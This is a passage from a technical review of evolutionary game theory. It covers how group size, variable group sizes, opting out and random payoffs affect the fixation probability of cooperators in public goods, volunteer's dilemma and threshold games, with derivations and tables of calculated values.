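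A later experiment did not find the peak. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, had the same people play in groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5, in eight sessions held two weeks apart. The benefit stopped growing after 10 cooperators in one version and after 20 in the other. Participants learned nothing about others' choices or their own earnings until the end. Of the 200 Spanish volunteers recruited, 163 took part in the first session and 107 completed all the decisions.

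Cooperation rose slightly with group size. The estimated odds of a person cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5, with no sign of a decline in the largest groups. The number of cooperators at which the benefit stopped growing made no measurable difference. About half of the participants defected every time and nearly a tenth always cooperated, so the trend came from the minority who changed their choices.

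This design avoids comparing different people, but everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest group last. If people became less cooperative over the four months for some other reason, the results would look like an effect of group size. Pereda and colleagues found no evidence that the more cooperative participants had dropped out, but this does not rule out a change in the people who stayed. Varying the order of group sizes across participants would separate the two explanations.

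## Large populations under selection of fixed strength

Under weak selection, a lineage's fate is almost entirely random. This stops being true if the selection intensity w stays fixed while the population grows, because the lineage must then pass through more and more states to reach fixation. Each state gives it a small advantage or disadvantage, and these effects compound. In a very large population, a lone cooperator's probability of fixation depends on the running total of these advantages and disadvantages.

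### The running total of payoff differences

With exponential fitness, the product of the first j transition ratios is exp(−w × the sum of the first j payoff differences). In a large population that sum is close to N × S(j/N), where

S(x) = ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt

and g is, as before, the payoff difference in a very large population. The fixation probability is then roughly

ρ_C ≈ 1 / Σ_j exp(−wN S(j/N))

with j running from 0 to N − 1.

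S(x) is the average total gain, divided by n, when the cooperators in a random group switch from defection to cooperation one at a time. The group consists of n individuals drawn at random from a population with a share x of cooperators, and all n start as defectors. The first to switch gains d_0, the second gains d_1, and so on. At x = 1 everyone switches, so S(1) is the average of the gain sequence, Σd_k/n.

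Two limits follow. If S(x) is positive for every x above zero and d_0 is positive, only the first few terms of the sum survive as N grows. They form a geometric series, and

ρ_C → 1 − exp(−w d_0)

If S falls below zero anywhere, the terms around its lowest point grow exponentially with N, so ρ_C shrinks roughly like exp(−wND), where D is the depth of that lowest point.

For two players, these limits match those that Sample and Allen proved, with −wS(1) in place of the integral I, the average of ln γ. The limit of ρ_C is then positive if d_0 and S(1) are both positive, but in larger groups S can still fall below zero at intermediate fractions of cooperators. In one example with groups of three, the first and third contributions each add 4.9 to every member's payoff, the second adds nothing, and contributing costs 3. The gains from contributing are 1.9, −3 and 1.9, S stays positive, and with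 w = 1 the limit of ρ_C is 0.85. If the first and third contributions add 4.7 instead, the gains are 1.7, −3 and 1.7. Cooperators still do better than defectors both when rare and when common, and the average gain is still positive, but S falls to −0.047 when 76% of the population cooperates, so ρ_C tends to zero.

The volunteer's dilemma is simpler, because g only falls and S is therefore lowest at one of its two ends. With a benefit of v = 5 and a cost of c = 1, S(1) = 5/n − 1. These are calculated values:

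| Group size n | S(1) | Limit of ρ_C for w = 0.1 | Weak selection in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.330 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.330 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.330 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 5 | 0 | 0.053 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 6 | −0.17 | 0 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 8 | −0.38 | 0 | Favours a lone volunteer |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0 | Opposes a lone volunteer |

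The first three limits are the same because the first few volunteers in a huge population almost never meet one another, so each gains 4 whatever the group size. A lineage that survives this early phase will eventually take over, so 0.330 is also the probability of surviving it.

Groups of five are the borderline case. The early states and the last states before fixation both contribute to the sum, however large the population is. Replacing the sum of payoff differences with N × S(1) would give a limit of 0.074, which is too high because the exact sum over all states is −4, not zero. Sample and Allen corrected the same kind of error in the two-player formula.

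### Why the order of the limits matters

Weak selection favours volunteers in groups of six, seven and eight, but at any fixed w their fixation probability ρ_C tends to zero as the population size N grows. For groups of six and w = 0.01, the full formula gives ρ_C above 1/N in populations of about 20 to 1,640. For w = 0.001, the upper limit is about 16,800. In both cases, selection starts to oppose volunteers when wN reaches about 17. For groups of eight, this happens when wN is only about 2.3.

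If w goes to zero first, wN falls below these values for any fixed population size. If N goes to infinity first, wN exceeds them for any fixed positive w. Sample and Allen formally defined both orders of limits. When weak selection comes first, a statement must hold for every large enough N whenever w is below some threshold, which may depend on N. When large populations come first, the statement must hold for every small enough w whenever N is above some threshold, which may depend on w.

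Sample and Allen's simplest illustration is a mutant with a constant advantage s. Its fixation probability is ρ ≈ 1/N + s/2 if the weak-selection limit is taken first, and ρ ≈ s if the large-population limit is taken first. Here the order changes only the size of the effect, but in games it can also change whether ρ exceeds the neutral value 1/N. The one-third law applies when the weak-selection limit is taken first, and Sample and Allen found no counterpart for the other order. In a two-player game with the large-population limit taken first, a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only if defection is neither the best reply to itself nor risk-dominant, apart from borderline cases.

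In two-player games, the order of the limits does not affect whether ρ_C or ρ_D is larger. The same is true of group games under exponential fitness, where the sign of S(1) determines which is larger at any w.

Souza and colleagues reached a related conclusion by classifying two-player games according to whether each type has the advantage when rare and whether each is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Earlier work had shown that only eight of the 16 combinations can occur. Souza and colleagues proved that, with w fixed, only five of the eight remain in large populations, apart from borderline payoffs. The limits above imply which three disappear. In one, selection favours takeover by a lone mutant of either type. The other two are coordination games in which selection favours takeover by one of the types, which is the situation the one-third law describes.

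### Thresholds at fixed strength

If a public good needs two or more contributors, a lone cooperator always loses by contributing. S is therefore negative at first, and ρ_C tends to zero at any fixed w. Group size still affects how fast it falls. The average benefit in S is v/n times the probability that a random group succeeds, so

S(x) = (v/n) × P(at least θ of n members contribute) − cx

The table gives calculated values for θ = 3, v = 8 and c = 1:

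| Group size n | Depth of the lowest point of S | Share of cooperators there | Extra individuals that divide ρ_C by ten (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 35% | 98 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 17% | 209 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 10% | 372 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 100% | 207 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 100% | 115 |

Groups of eight are best for the fixation of cooperation. Larger groups shorten the early stage in which contributors rarely meet, but in groups of nine or more, the last stage before fixation is the greater obstacle because v/n is less than the cost of contributing. The best size therefore depends on the value of the good, v, and is 20 when v = 20. Under weak selection, the best sizes are four and five, and they stay the same when v = 20.

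The ranking of group sizes changes well before selection is strong. In a large population with wN = 5, ρ_C is 1.78 times the neutral value in groups of eight and 1.66 times in groups of five. Selection begins to disfavor a lone cooperator at a wN of about 13 in groups of five and about 35 in groups of eight.

### What remains of a complicated game

S also determines what happens from other starting points. If a share x of a large population cooperates, cooperators take over with probability

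φ(x) ≈ ∫₀ˣ exp(−wN S(t)) dt / ∫₀¹ exp(−wN S(t)) dt

When wN is large, this curve rises only where S is near its minimum. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, worked out the consequences for almost any n-player game. They let selection weaken as the population grows, but slowly enough for wN to keep increasing, so their setting lies between the two orders of limits.

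The main theorem describes φ as a weighted mixture with one component for each local minimum of S. A minimum at x = 0 or x = 1 contributes the fixation curve of a mutant with constant fitness. A minimum in between contributes the curve of a two-player coordination game, which is close to zero below the invasion barrier and close to one above it. The weights depend exponentially on the depths of the minima, so if one minimum is deeper than all the others, only its component remains in the limit. A twenty-player game then has the same kind of large-population curve as a stag hunt or a mutant with constant fitness.

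One of Chalub and Souza's four-player games has gains of 2, −4, 4 and −3. An infinite population playing it settles at about 17% cooperators if it starts below 56%, and at about 71% if it starts above. But S is lowest at x = 1, so in a large finite population defectors eventually take over from almost every starting point. The fixation curve is the same as if cooperators were at a constant disadvantage, so it doesn't show either stable mixture.

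A stable mixture can produce a plateau, a range of starting shares from which cooperators have the same chance of winning, strictly between zero and one. This happens only if S has two equally deep lowest points, one on each side of the mixture. A four-player game with gains of −5, 9, −9 and 5 is one example. From any starting share between about 19% and 81%, a large population first moves towards an even mixture, and cooperators then win half the time. Even a tiny change in payoffs makes one of the lowest points deeper than the other, and the chance of winning becomes zero or one. Rounding errors can have the same effect. When Chalub and Souza evaluated the exact fixation formula for this game on a computer, the result for an even start drifted towards zero in large populations, although by symmetry it must be one half.

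A tie between an interior minimum and an end point does not always produce a lasting plateau below 1. Chalub and Souza present a three-player game with gains of −9, 15 and −9 as having a lasting plateau at 0.93. Its lowest points are at x = 1/4 and x = 1, but by their own theorem the weight gradually concentrates entirely at x = 1/4. The calculated plateau therefore rises toward 1, from about 0.98 at wN = 100 to about 0.993 at wN = 1,000.

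For a game with a single stable mixture and no other equilibrium between 0 and 1, the tie requires S(1) = 0. In a two-player game, this happens only if the mixture is half and half. With three players, the mixture can lie anywhere between one third and two thirds, and Chalub and Souza prove that mixtures closer to 0 or 1 require ever larger groups.

### From a curve back to a game

In the earlier paper *From fixation probabilities to d-player games*, Chalub and Souza (2018) started from a fixation curve and looked for a game that produces it under the Wright–Fisher process. They had already proved that, for a population of a given size, every choice of fixation probabilities strictly between zero and one, one for each mixed starting composition, can be produced exactly by some set of relative fitnesses. They then showed that a game with enough players can approximate those fitnesses as closely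 as desired.

They then searched for the game with the fewest players that could match each curve in a population of 100, allowing an error of 0.01 at each starting point. A smooth curve like those a dominant type produces needed only two players. Two S-shaped coordination curves needed three and five, and two curves with the flatter middle typical of coexistence needed four. Small changes to a curve sometimes greatly changed the number of players needed. One curve that always rises needed four, while a nearly identical one that falls slightly in the middle needed seven.

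On such a falling stretch, starting with more cooperators makes their takeover less likely. This is possible in the Wright–Fisher process because a whole generation changes at once and can jump over intermediate states. In the Moran process the population must pass through every state, so the curve always rises. Any rising curve then gives the transition ratios directly, since γ_i is the ratio of successive increments:

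γ_i = (φ_(i+1) − φ_i)/(φ_i − φ_(i−1))

The variety allowed by the 2018 result applies to one population size at a time, and a different N generally requires a different game. Chalub and Souza left open how ρ_C behaves for a fixed game as N becomes large. Their 2026 paper suggests that most of the variety disappears in that limit.

### A new shape of ρ against N

As the population grows with w fixed, ρ_C tends either to the positive value 1 − exp(−w d_0) or to zero, unless the payoffs are borderline. Two-player games have the same two limits, so any new shape of ρ_C as a function of population size must come from additional turns at smaller population sizes.

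Such shapes exist. In the three-player game with gains of 1.9, −3 and 1.9, exponential fitness and w = 1 give these calculated values:

| Population size N | ρ_C |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00236 |
| 5 | 0.00256 |
| 9 | 0.00249 |
| 20 | 0.00297 |
| 100 | 0.053 |
| Limit | 0.850 |

ρ_C rises, falls and then rises towards a positive limit, a course that is not among the eight that Pires and Broom found for two players. As N grows from 3, cooperators benefit because they no longer always share a group with the defectors. Between N = 5 and N = 9, this improvement is smaller than the effect of the extra states that a lineage must cross, many of them in the middle range where second contributions are wasted. Beyond N = 9, the early advantage grows faster than the later disadvantage.

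The fall is only about 3% because the middle of S is not very close to zero. If the useful contributions added between 4.8 and 4.9, the fall would be longer and deeper. In larger groups, S can have several low points just above zero, and each could keep ρ_C low over a different range of population sizes, so games with more players may produce still more turns. None of the papers discussed here classifies the possible shapes for group games, and Pires and Broom's list covers only pairs.

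### Varying the strength of selection

Larger groups do not give the fixation probability ρ more turning points when the selection strength w varies and the population size N stays fixed. Wu and colleagues proved that, with exponential fitness, ρ either always rises with w, always falls with w, or rises to a single maximum and then falls. This holds for any group size, payoffs and population size, except that ρ is constant if the two types always earn the same payoff.

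The reason is visible in the denominator of ρ, which is

1 + Σ_j exp(−wA_j)

where A_j is the sum of the first j payoff differences. As a function of w, every term is either constant or a curve that bends upwards. Their sum also bends upwards, so it has at most one minimum, and ρ has at most one maximum. Wu and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the derivative of ρ can change sign only once, and only from positive to negative.

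The denominator equals N when w = 0, so if it is below N at some positive w, it is also below N at every smaller positive w. A type that selection favours at one intensity is therefore favoured at all lower ones, but it may no longer be favoured when selection is stronger. In a large population with volunteers in groups of six, ρ_C is about 1.2 times the neutral value at wN = 1 and nearly twice the neutral value at wN = 7. It returns to the neutral value near wN = 17.

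### When fixation takes too long

Antal and Scheuring showed that a lone mutant's successful takeover takes the same average time whether the mutant is a cooperator or a defector. Reversing any path from one cooperator to full cooperation gives a path from one defector to full defection with the same length and the same relative probability among successful takeovers. The argument applies to any process that changes i by at most one per step, so it also covers group games.

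A mutant with an advantage can take longer to fix than a neutral one. Wu and colleagues examined this in a population of ten, where a neutral mutant takes 90 steps on average to fix. In their game, played in groups of size n, a resident always gets 1 and a mutant with k mutant co-players gets 2 − (k + 1)/n, so the mutant's advantage shrinks as its type spreads. They compared n = 2, 4 and 8 and found a greater slowdown in larger groups. The delays calculated from their payoffs at w = 0.1 are about 1.1%, 1.6% and 1.8%, respectively.

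Under weak selection, an advantage that shrinks as the mutants spread delays their fixation. Such an advantage amounts to a constant advantage, which does not change the average duration of successful takeovers, plus a pull towards intermediate frequencies, which lengthens it.

However, this example does not show that playing in larger groups is itself what slows fixation. The gains fall in equal steps, so the game is equivalent to a set of pairwise games. The payoff difference is

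Δπ(i) = [(n − 1)/n] × (N − i)/(N − 1)

and increasing the group size has exactly the same effect as increasing w. The delay reaches the same maximum of about 3.4% for all three group sizes, at w ≈ 0.53 in pairs, 0.36 in groups of four and 0.30 in groups of eight. Under stronger selection, the advantage speeds up fixation in all three.

A stable mixture delays fixation far longer than this. S has a local maximum at a stable mixture, and the population must move against selection to leave it. When there is only one stable mixture, the time to fixation grows roughly as exp(wNH), where H is the height of that maximum above the higher of S(0) = 0 and S(1). In the volunteer's dilemma with v = 5 and c = 1, H is 0.10 in pairs, 0.30 in groups of three and 0.44 in groups of four. With w = 0.1, the time therefore grows tenfold for every 230 individuals added to the population when they interact in pairs,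 every 77 in groups of three and every 52 in groups of four.

A lone volunteer has the same limiting fixation probability, 0.330, in all three cases, but fixation is not equally relevant in each. In a population of 1,000 with groups of four, the exponential factor is about 10¹⁹, so the population would stay at about 42% volunteers for longer than anyone could observe it, and new mutations would arise long before fixation. The value 0.330 is still useful as the chance that volunteers become established.

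In games with an invasion barrier but no stable mixture, such as one where a good needs contributions from everyone in a group of three, takeovers from a single cooperator are extremely rare in a large population. The few that succeed are fast, because chance must carry the lineage over the barrier quickly if at all, and selection then completes the takeover. The time they take is proportional to N ln N, as in Antal and Scheuring's result for coordination games. In the earlier game, with groups of five and a threshold of three, takeovers are slow because a stable mixture lies beyond the barrier.

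This also weakens Chalub and Souza's suggestion that lasting mixtures are rare except perhaps in populations of intermediate size. They connect the disappearance of stable mixtures from the fixation curve with Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. But the fixation curve shows only which type eventually takes over. A mixture that doesn't appear in the curve can still persist for a time that grows exponentially with wN, and wN increases with population size in their model too.

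## Groups of varying size and uncertain payoffs

Wolf packs, bird flocks and insect colonies vary widely in size, but every group in the models so far has the same size n. Replacing the varying sizes with their average can be misleading for two reasons. First, payoffs do not change linearly with n. In the linear public goods game, a contributor gets back r/2 per unit contributed in a pair, r/3 in a group of three and r/4 in a group of four, so going from three members to two raises this return by twice as much as going from three to four lowers it. Second, a randomly chosen individual is more likely to belong to a large group than to a small one, because large groups have more members.

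### Averages over groups and over individuals

Peña and Nöldeke (2015), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, call the size of a randomly chosen individual's group the experienced group size. Its average equals the average group size plus the variance in group size divided by the average group size. If half of all groups are pairs and half are groups of four, the average group size is 3, but two thirds of individuals are in groups of four, so the average experienced size is 3.33.

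The table compares these groups with groups of three in the linear game. The fixation probabilities are for N = 100, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, and the neutral value is 0.01.

| Group sizes | Average return on a contribution | r must exceed (large population) | ρ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups of three | 0.333r | 3 | 0.0090 |
| Half the groups are pairs, half are fours | 0.333r | 3 | 0.0090 |
| Half the individuals are in pairs, half in fours | 0.375r | 2.67 | 0.0161 |

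In the second row, the higher return in pairs exactly offsets the larger number of individuals in groups of four. This holds for any mixture of sizes, because the average of 1/n over individuals is 1 divided by the average group size. The fixed-size condition for the linear game therefore still applies, with n as the average over groups. In the third row, two thirds of the groups are pairs, so the average group size is only 2.67.

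This simple rule fails in other games. Peña and Nöldeke studied games in which the gains d_k depend on the number of cooperating co-players but not on group size. If the gain sequence is convex, meaning that its steps never get smaller, more variation in experienced size around the same average helps cooperators. This is because the average gain is also a convex function of group size, so a mix of small and large groups gives a higher average gain than groups of the middle size. If the sequence is concave, more variation hurts cooperators. Variation in the actual group sizes also raises the average experienced size, so its effect on cooperators is certain only if the gains are convex and rising, or concave and falling.

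The volunteer's dilemma has convex but falling gains. Under weak selection in a large population, selection favours a lone volunteer in groups of three only if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 2. This bound drops to 1.88 if half the individuals are in pairs and half are in groups of four, but rises to 2.05 if half the groups are pairs and half are groups of four. Under weak selection, variation in group size always helps a lone volunteer if the average size that individuals experience is held constant, and always hurts if the average size of the groups is held constant.

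### Why very small groups matter

Broom and colleagues examined infinite populations in which group size follows a negative binomial distribution, whose spread can change while its average stays the same. They kept the average number of co-players that an individual meets constant. In one of their examples, this average is five and each contribution of 1 produces 4, shared equally by the group. These values come from their formulas:

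| Variance in number of co-players | Average group size | Cooperators' payoff advantage | Part due to lone individuals | Part due to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.8 | 0.433 | 0.500 | −0.067 |
| 10 | 4.3 | −0.062 | 0.094 | −0.156 |
| 5.25 | 5.0 | −0.198 | 0.023 | −0.221 |

Cooperators do better as group size varies more, because more individuals are in groups so small that contributors get back at least what they put in. With the most variable sizes, one individual in six is alone, and a contributor who is alone keeps all 4 units it produces. Without these individuals, cooperators would do worse than defectors in every row. At w = 0.1, the lineage of a single cooperator would take over a very large population with probability 0.042 with the most variable sizes, and almost never in the other two cases.

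The most variable distribution also has the smallest average group size. Only that average matters in the linear game, so variation would have had no effect there if Broom and colleagues had held the average constant.

They found that variation in group size also favoured cooperation in their examples of synergistic and discounted public goods, the volunteer's dilemma and the snowdrift game. But it made no difference in a game where contributors receive no share of their own contribution, because contributing then costs the same at every group size. They conclude that varying group size can greatly strengthen existing mechanisms for cooperation but is not a new mechanism itself.

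Lone individuals also matter in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024), where people join and leave groups that play the snowdrift game. Someone alone must shovel to get home, so defectors can disappear entirely if enough people are alone. However, the model exaggerates this effect because it weights each group size by its share of groups rather than its share of individuals. If half the groups are single individuals and half are pairs, full cooperation is stable under the model's weighting when the benefit exceeds 1.5 times the cost. Weighting by individuals raises this threshold to twice the cost.

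### Thresholds and shared resources

Very small groups cannot produce a public good that needs several contributors. In a game with a threshold of two contributors, a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and an average of five co-players, the formulas of Broom and colleagues give rare cooperators a smaller advantage when group sizes vary more. When 10% of the population cooperates, their advantage is 0.11 with the most variable sizes and 0.51 with the least variable. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators are at a disadvantage, but it is smaller with the most variable sizes (0.31) than with the least variable (0.82), because some of the small groups still need a contribution. If the threshold is above the average number of co-players, the pattern reverses, and variation helps cooperators while they are rare, since only unusually large groups are likely to contain enough of them.

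The effect of variation in group size on the fixation of cooperation depends on whether groups are already close to the best size. With a threshold of three, a lone cooperator in a large population under weak selection needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 if all groups have five members. The required ratio rises to 5.8 if half the individuals are in groups of three and half in groups of seven. Groups of ten are too large for this threshold, and variation helps by lowering the ratio from 6.9 to 6.5 when individuals are split equally between groups of five and fifteen.

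Variation in group size also has mixed effects in the hawk-dove game, a commons dilemma. More variation leads to more doves when the resource is worth little compared with the cost of losing a fight, but fewer when it is worth a lot. In the example where the resource is worth four times that cost, doves persist only when group size varies least.

These comparisons assume that both types experience the same distribution of group sizes. Hansen and Chalub (2024), in *Population dynamics and games of variable size*, let each type choose how many players take part. They show that changing these choices can turn the fixation curve of a coexistence game into that of a coordination game, even if the payoffs stay the same.

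### Players who miss the game

Illness or a flooded road can shrink a group at the last moment. *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (Ginsberg and Fu, 2018) models a linear public goods game in which each of n invited players fails to take part with probability α, regardless of type. Anyone who misses the game gets a fixed payoff, as does a player who turns up alone. These payoffs are the same for cooperators and defectors, so they cancel out of the payoff difference, which is again constant, and the earlier exact formula for ρ_C applies.

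The multiplication factor that cooperators need falls from n(N − 1)/(N − n) when nobody opts out towards 2(N − 1)/(N − 2) as α approaches 1, because nearly every game that still takes place has only two players. These values are calculated for a population of ten and groups of five invited players, with c = w = 1 and a neutral value of 0.1:

| Chance of missing the game, α | Average number who turn up | Average size of games that take place | r must exceed | ρ_C for r = 4 |
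|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4.02 | 6.05 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.88 | 3.65 | 0.122 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.42 | 2.87 | 0.145 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 2.32 | 0.103 |

At α = 0.5, an average of 2.5 players turn up. For a group of 2.5, the condition for compulsory games requires an r of only 3, but the actual requirement is 3.65. Ginsberg and Fu attribute the difference to random variation in group size. More precisely, it comes from games that do not take place because one person or nobody turns up. These occasions lower the average attendance without giving cooperators any return. Leaving them out raises the average to 2.88, for which the compulsory condition gives exactly 3.65. Variation among the games that do take place makes no difference, just as in the example with pairs and groups of four.

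A higher α makes the remaining games more favourable to cooperators but also reduces how often anyone plays. For r = 4, ρ_C is therefore highest when players miss about two thirds of their games, and it returns to the neutral value as α approaches 1.

Ginsberg and Fu also let the tendency to opt out evolve in two-player games. If r is below 2(N − 1)/(N − 2), small mutations lead the population towards defection and then towards not playing. Once nobody plays, the tendency to cooperate can drift at random, because it no longer affects payoffs. If it drifts high enough, selection favours taking part again, which gives participating cooperators a temporary chance to spread.

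### Players who leave for good

Wardil and Amaral (2018), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, studied a repeated game in which groups shrink. Ten players from a population of 100 start a linear public goods game, and after each round each player either stays, with a fixed probability q, or leaves permanently. The game ends when fewer than two players remain or after a maximum number of rounds. Cooperators always contribute and defectors never do, so there is no reciprocity.

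The fixed-size condition implies that cooperators do better than defectors in groups smaller than Nr/(N + r − 1), which is 7.5 for r = 8. If everybody stays, the group remains at ten and defectors do better in every round. If players leave quickly, the group soon becomes small enough to favour cooperators, but the game ends after a few more rounds. Cooperation is therefore most likely to fix when players have an intermediate chance of staying.

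Wardil and Amaral estimate the best value as

q = (1/10)^(1/(T − 1))

where T is the maximum number of rounds. This is 0.77 for 10 rounds and 0.98 for 100. At this value, the average group shrinks to one member just as the last round begins. The formula replaces the random group size with its average, which is slightly inaccurate because games stop when only one player is left. Adding up the exact payoffs for r = 8 and 10 rounds puts the best value near 0.81.

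The effect on fixation is small at a selection intensity of 0.001. For r = 8 and 10 rounds, ρ_C is about 0.0101 at its highest and 0.0099 if nobody leaves, compared with a neutral value of 0.01. The disadvantage of staying too long comes entirely from the limit on rounds. Without a limit, the advantage keeps growing as the chance of staying rises, because the favourable late stage lasts longer.

### Payoffs that change at random

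Payoffs can also vary while group size stays the same, for example when the weather affects how much food a hunt brings in. *Evolution of cooperation with respect to fixation probabilities in multi-player games* (Kroumi, Martin and Lessard, 2022) studies group games with random payoffs in finite populations. More variable payoffs for defectors raise ρ_C and lower ρ_D, while more variable payoffs for cooperators do the opposite. *Effect of Variability in Payoffs on Conditions for the Evolution of Cooperation* reports the same pattern for two-player games.

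Variation is harmful because success in a population of fixed size depends on a type's share of all offspring. Suppose half the population cooperates, defectors have a fitness of 1, and cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Cooperators then produce 60% of offspring in good times and 33% in bad times. Their average share is 47%, although their average fitness equals that of defectors. Cooperators' gains are limited in good times because they compete against many other successful cooperators.

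Kroumi and Lessard (2022), in *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs*, derive the size of this penalty for a Moran process in which the whole payoff table changes independently at each step. All individuals of the same type in the same kind of group are therefore lucky or unlucky together. If the payoffs of the two types vary independently of each other, the cooperators' average advantage in a large population becomes

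average payoff difference − xV_C + (1 − x)V_D

where V_C and V_D are the variances of the two types' average payoffs and x is the share of cooperators. Each type's penalty is proportional to its share of the population, because a common type competes mostly against itself.

A lone cooperator's descendants usually remain rare, so variation in defectors' payoffs matters more to them. Suppose cooperating always costs c on average and the variances do not depend on x. Applying the weights from the one-third law, selection favours a lone cooperator's takeover if

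V_D > 1.5c + V_C/2

If c is 0.01 and cooperators' payoffs do not vary, the standard deviation of defectors' payoffs must be more than about 0.12, compared with a background fitness of 1. A cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector only if V_D exceeds 2c + V_C, because all stages count equally in this comparison.

Group size matters if only some of the defectors' payoffs vary. Kroumi and Lessard measured the average frequency of cooperation when mutations keep occurring, which amounts to comparing ρ_C with ρ_D if mutations are rare. Suppose that only b_0, the payoff to a defector whose co-players all defect, varies. For cooperation to be favored, the variance of b_0 must exceed 2n times the cost. This is 4 times the cost in pairs and 10 times in groups of five, because fewer defectors in larger groups have no cooperators among their co-players. If only the payoff to a defector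 among n − 1 cooperators varies, its variance must exceed 12 times the cost in pairs and 90 times in groups of five. These thresholds are higher because such groups are common only when defectors are rare, and the penalty on defectors is then small.

Kroumi and colleagues found that in social dilemmas with random costs and benefits, cooperation is more likely to evolve when these vary little, groups are small, and high costs tend to coincide with high benefits. The last condition helps because a given cost reduces a cooperator's reproduction by a smaller share when everyone's payoff is high than when payoffs are low.
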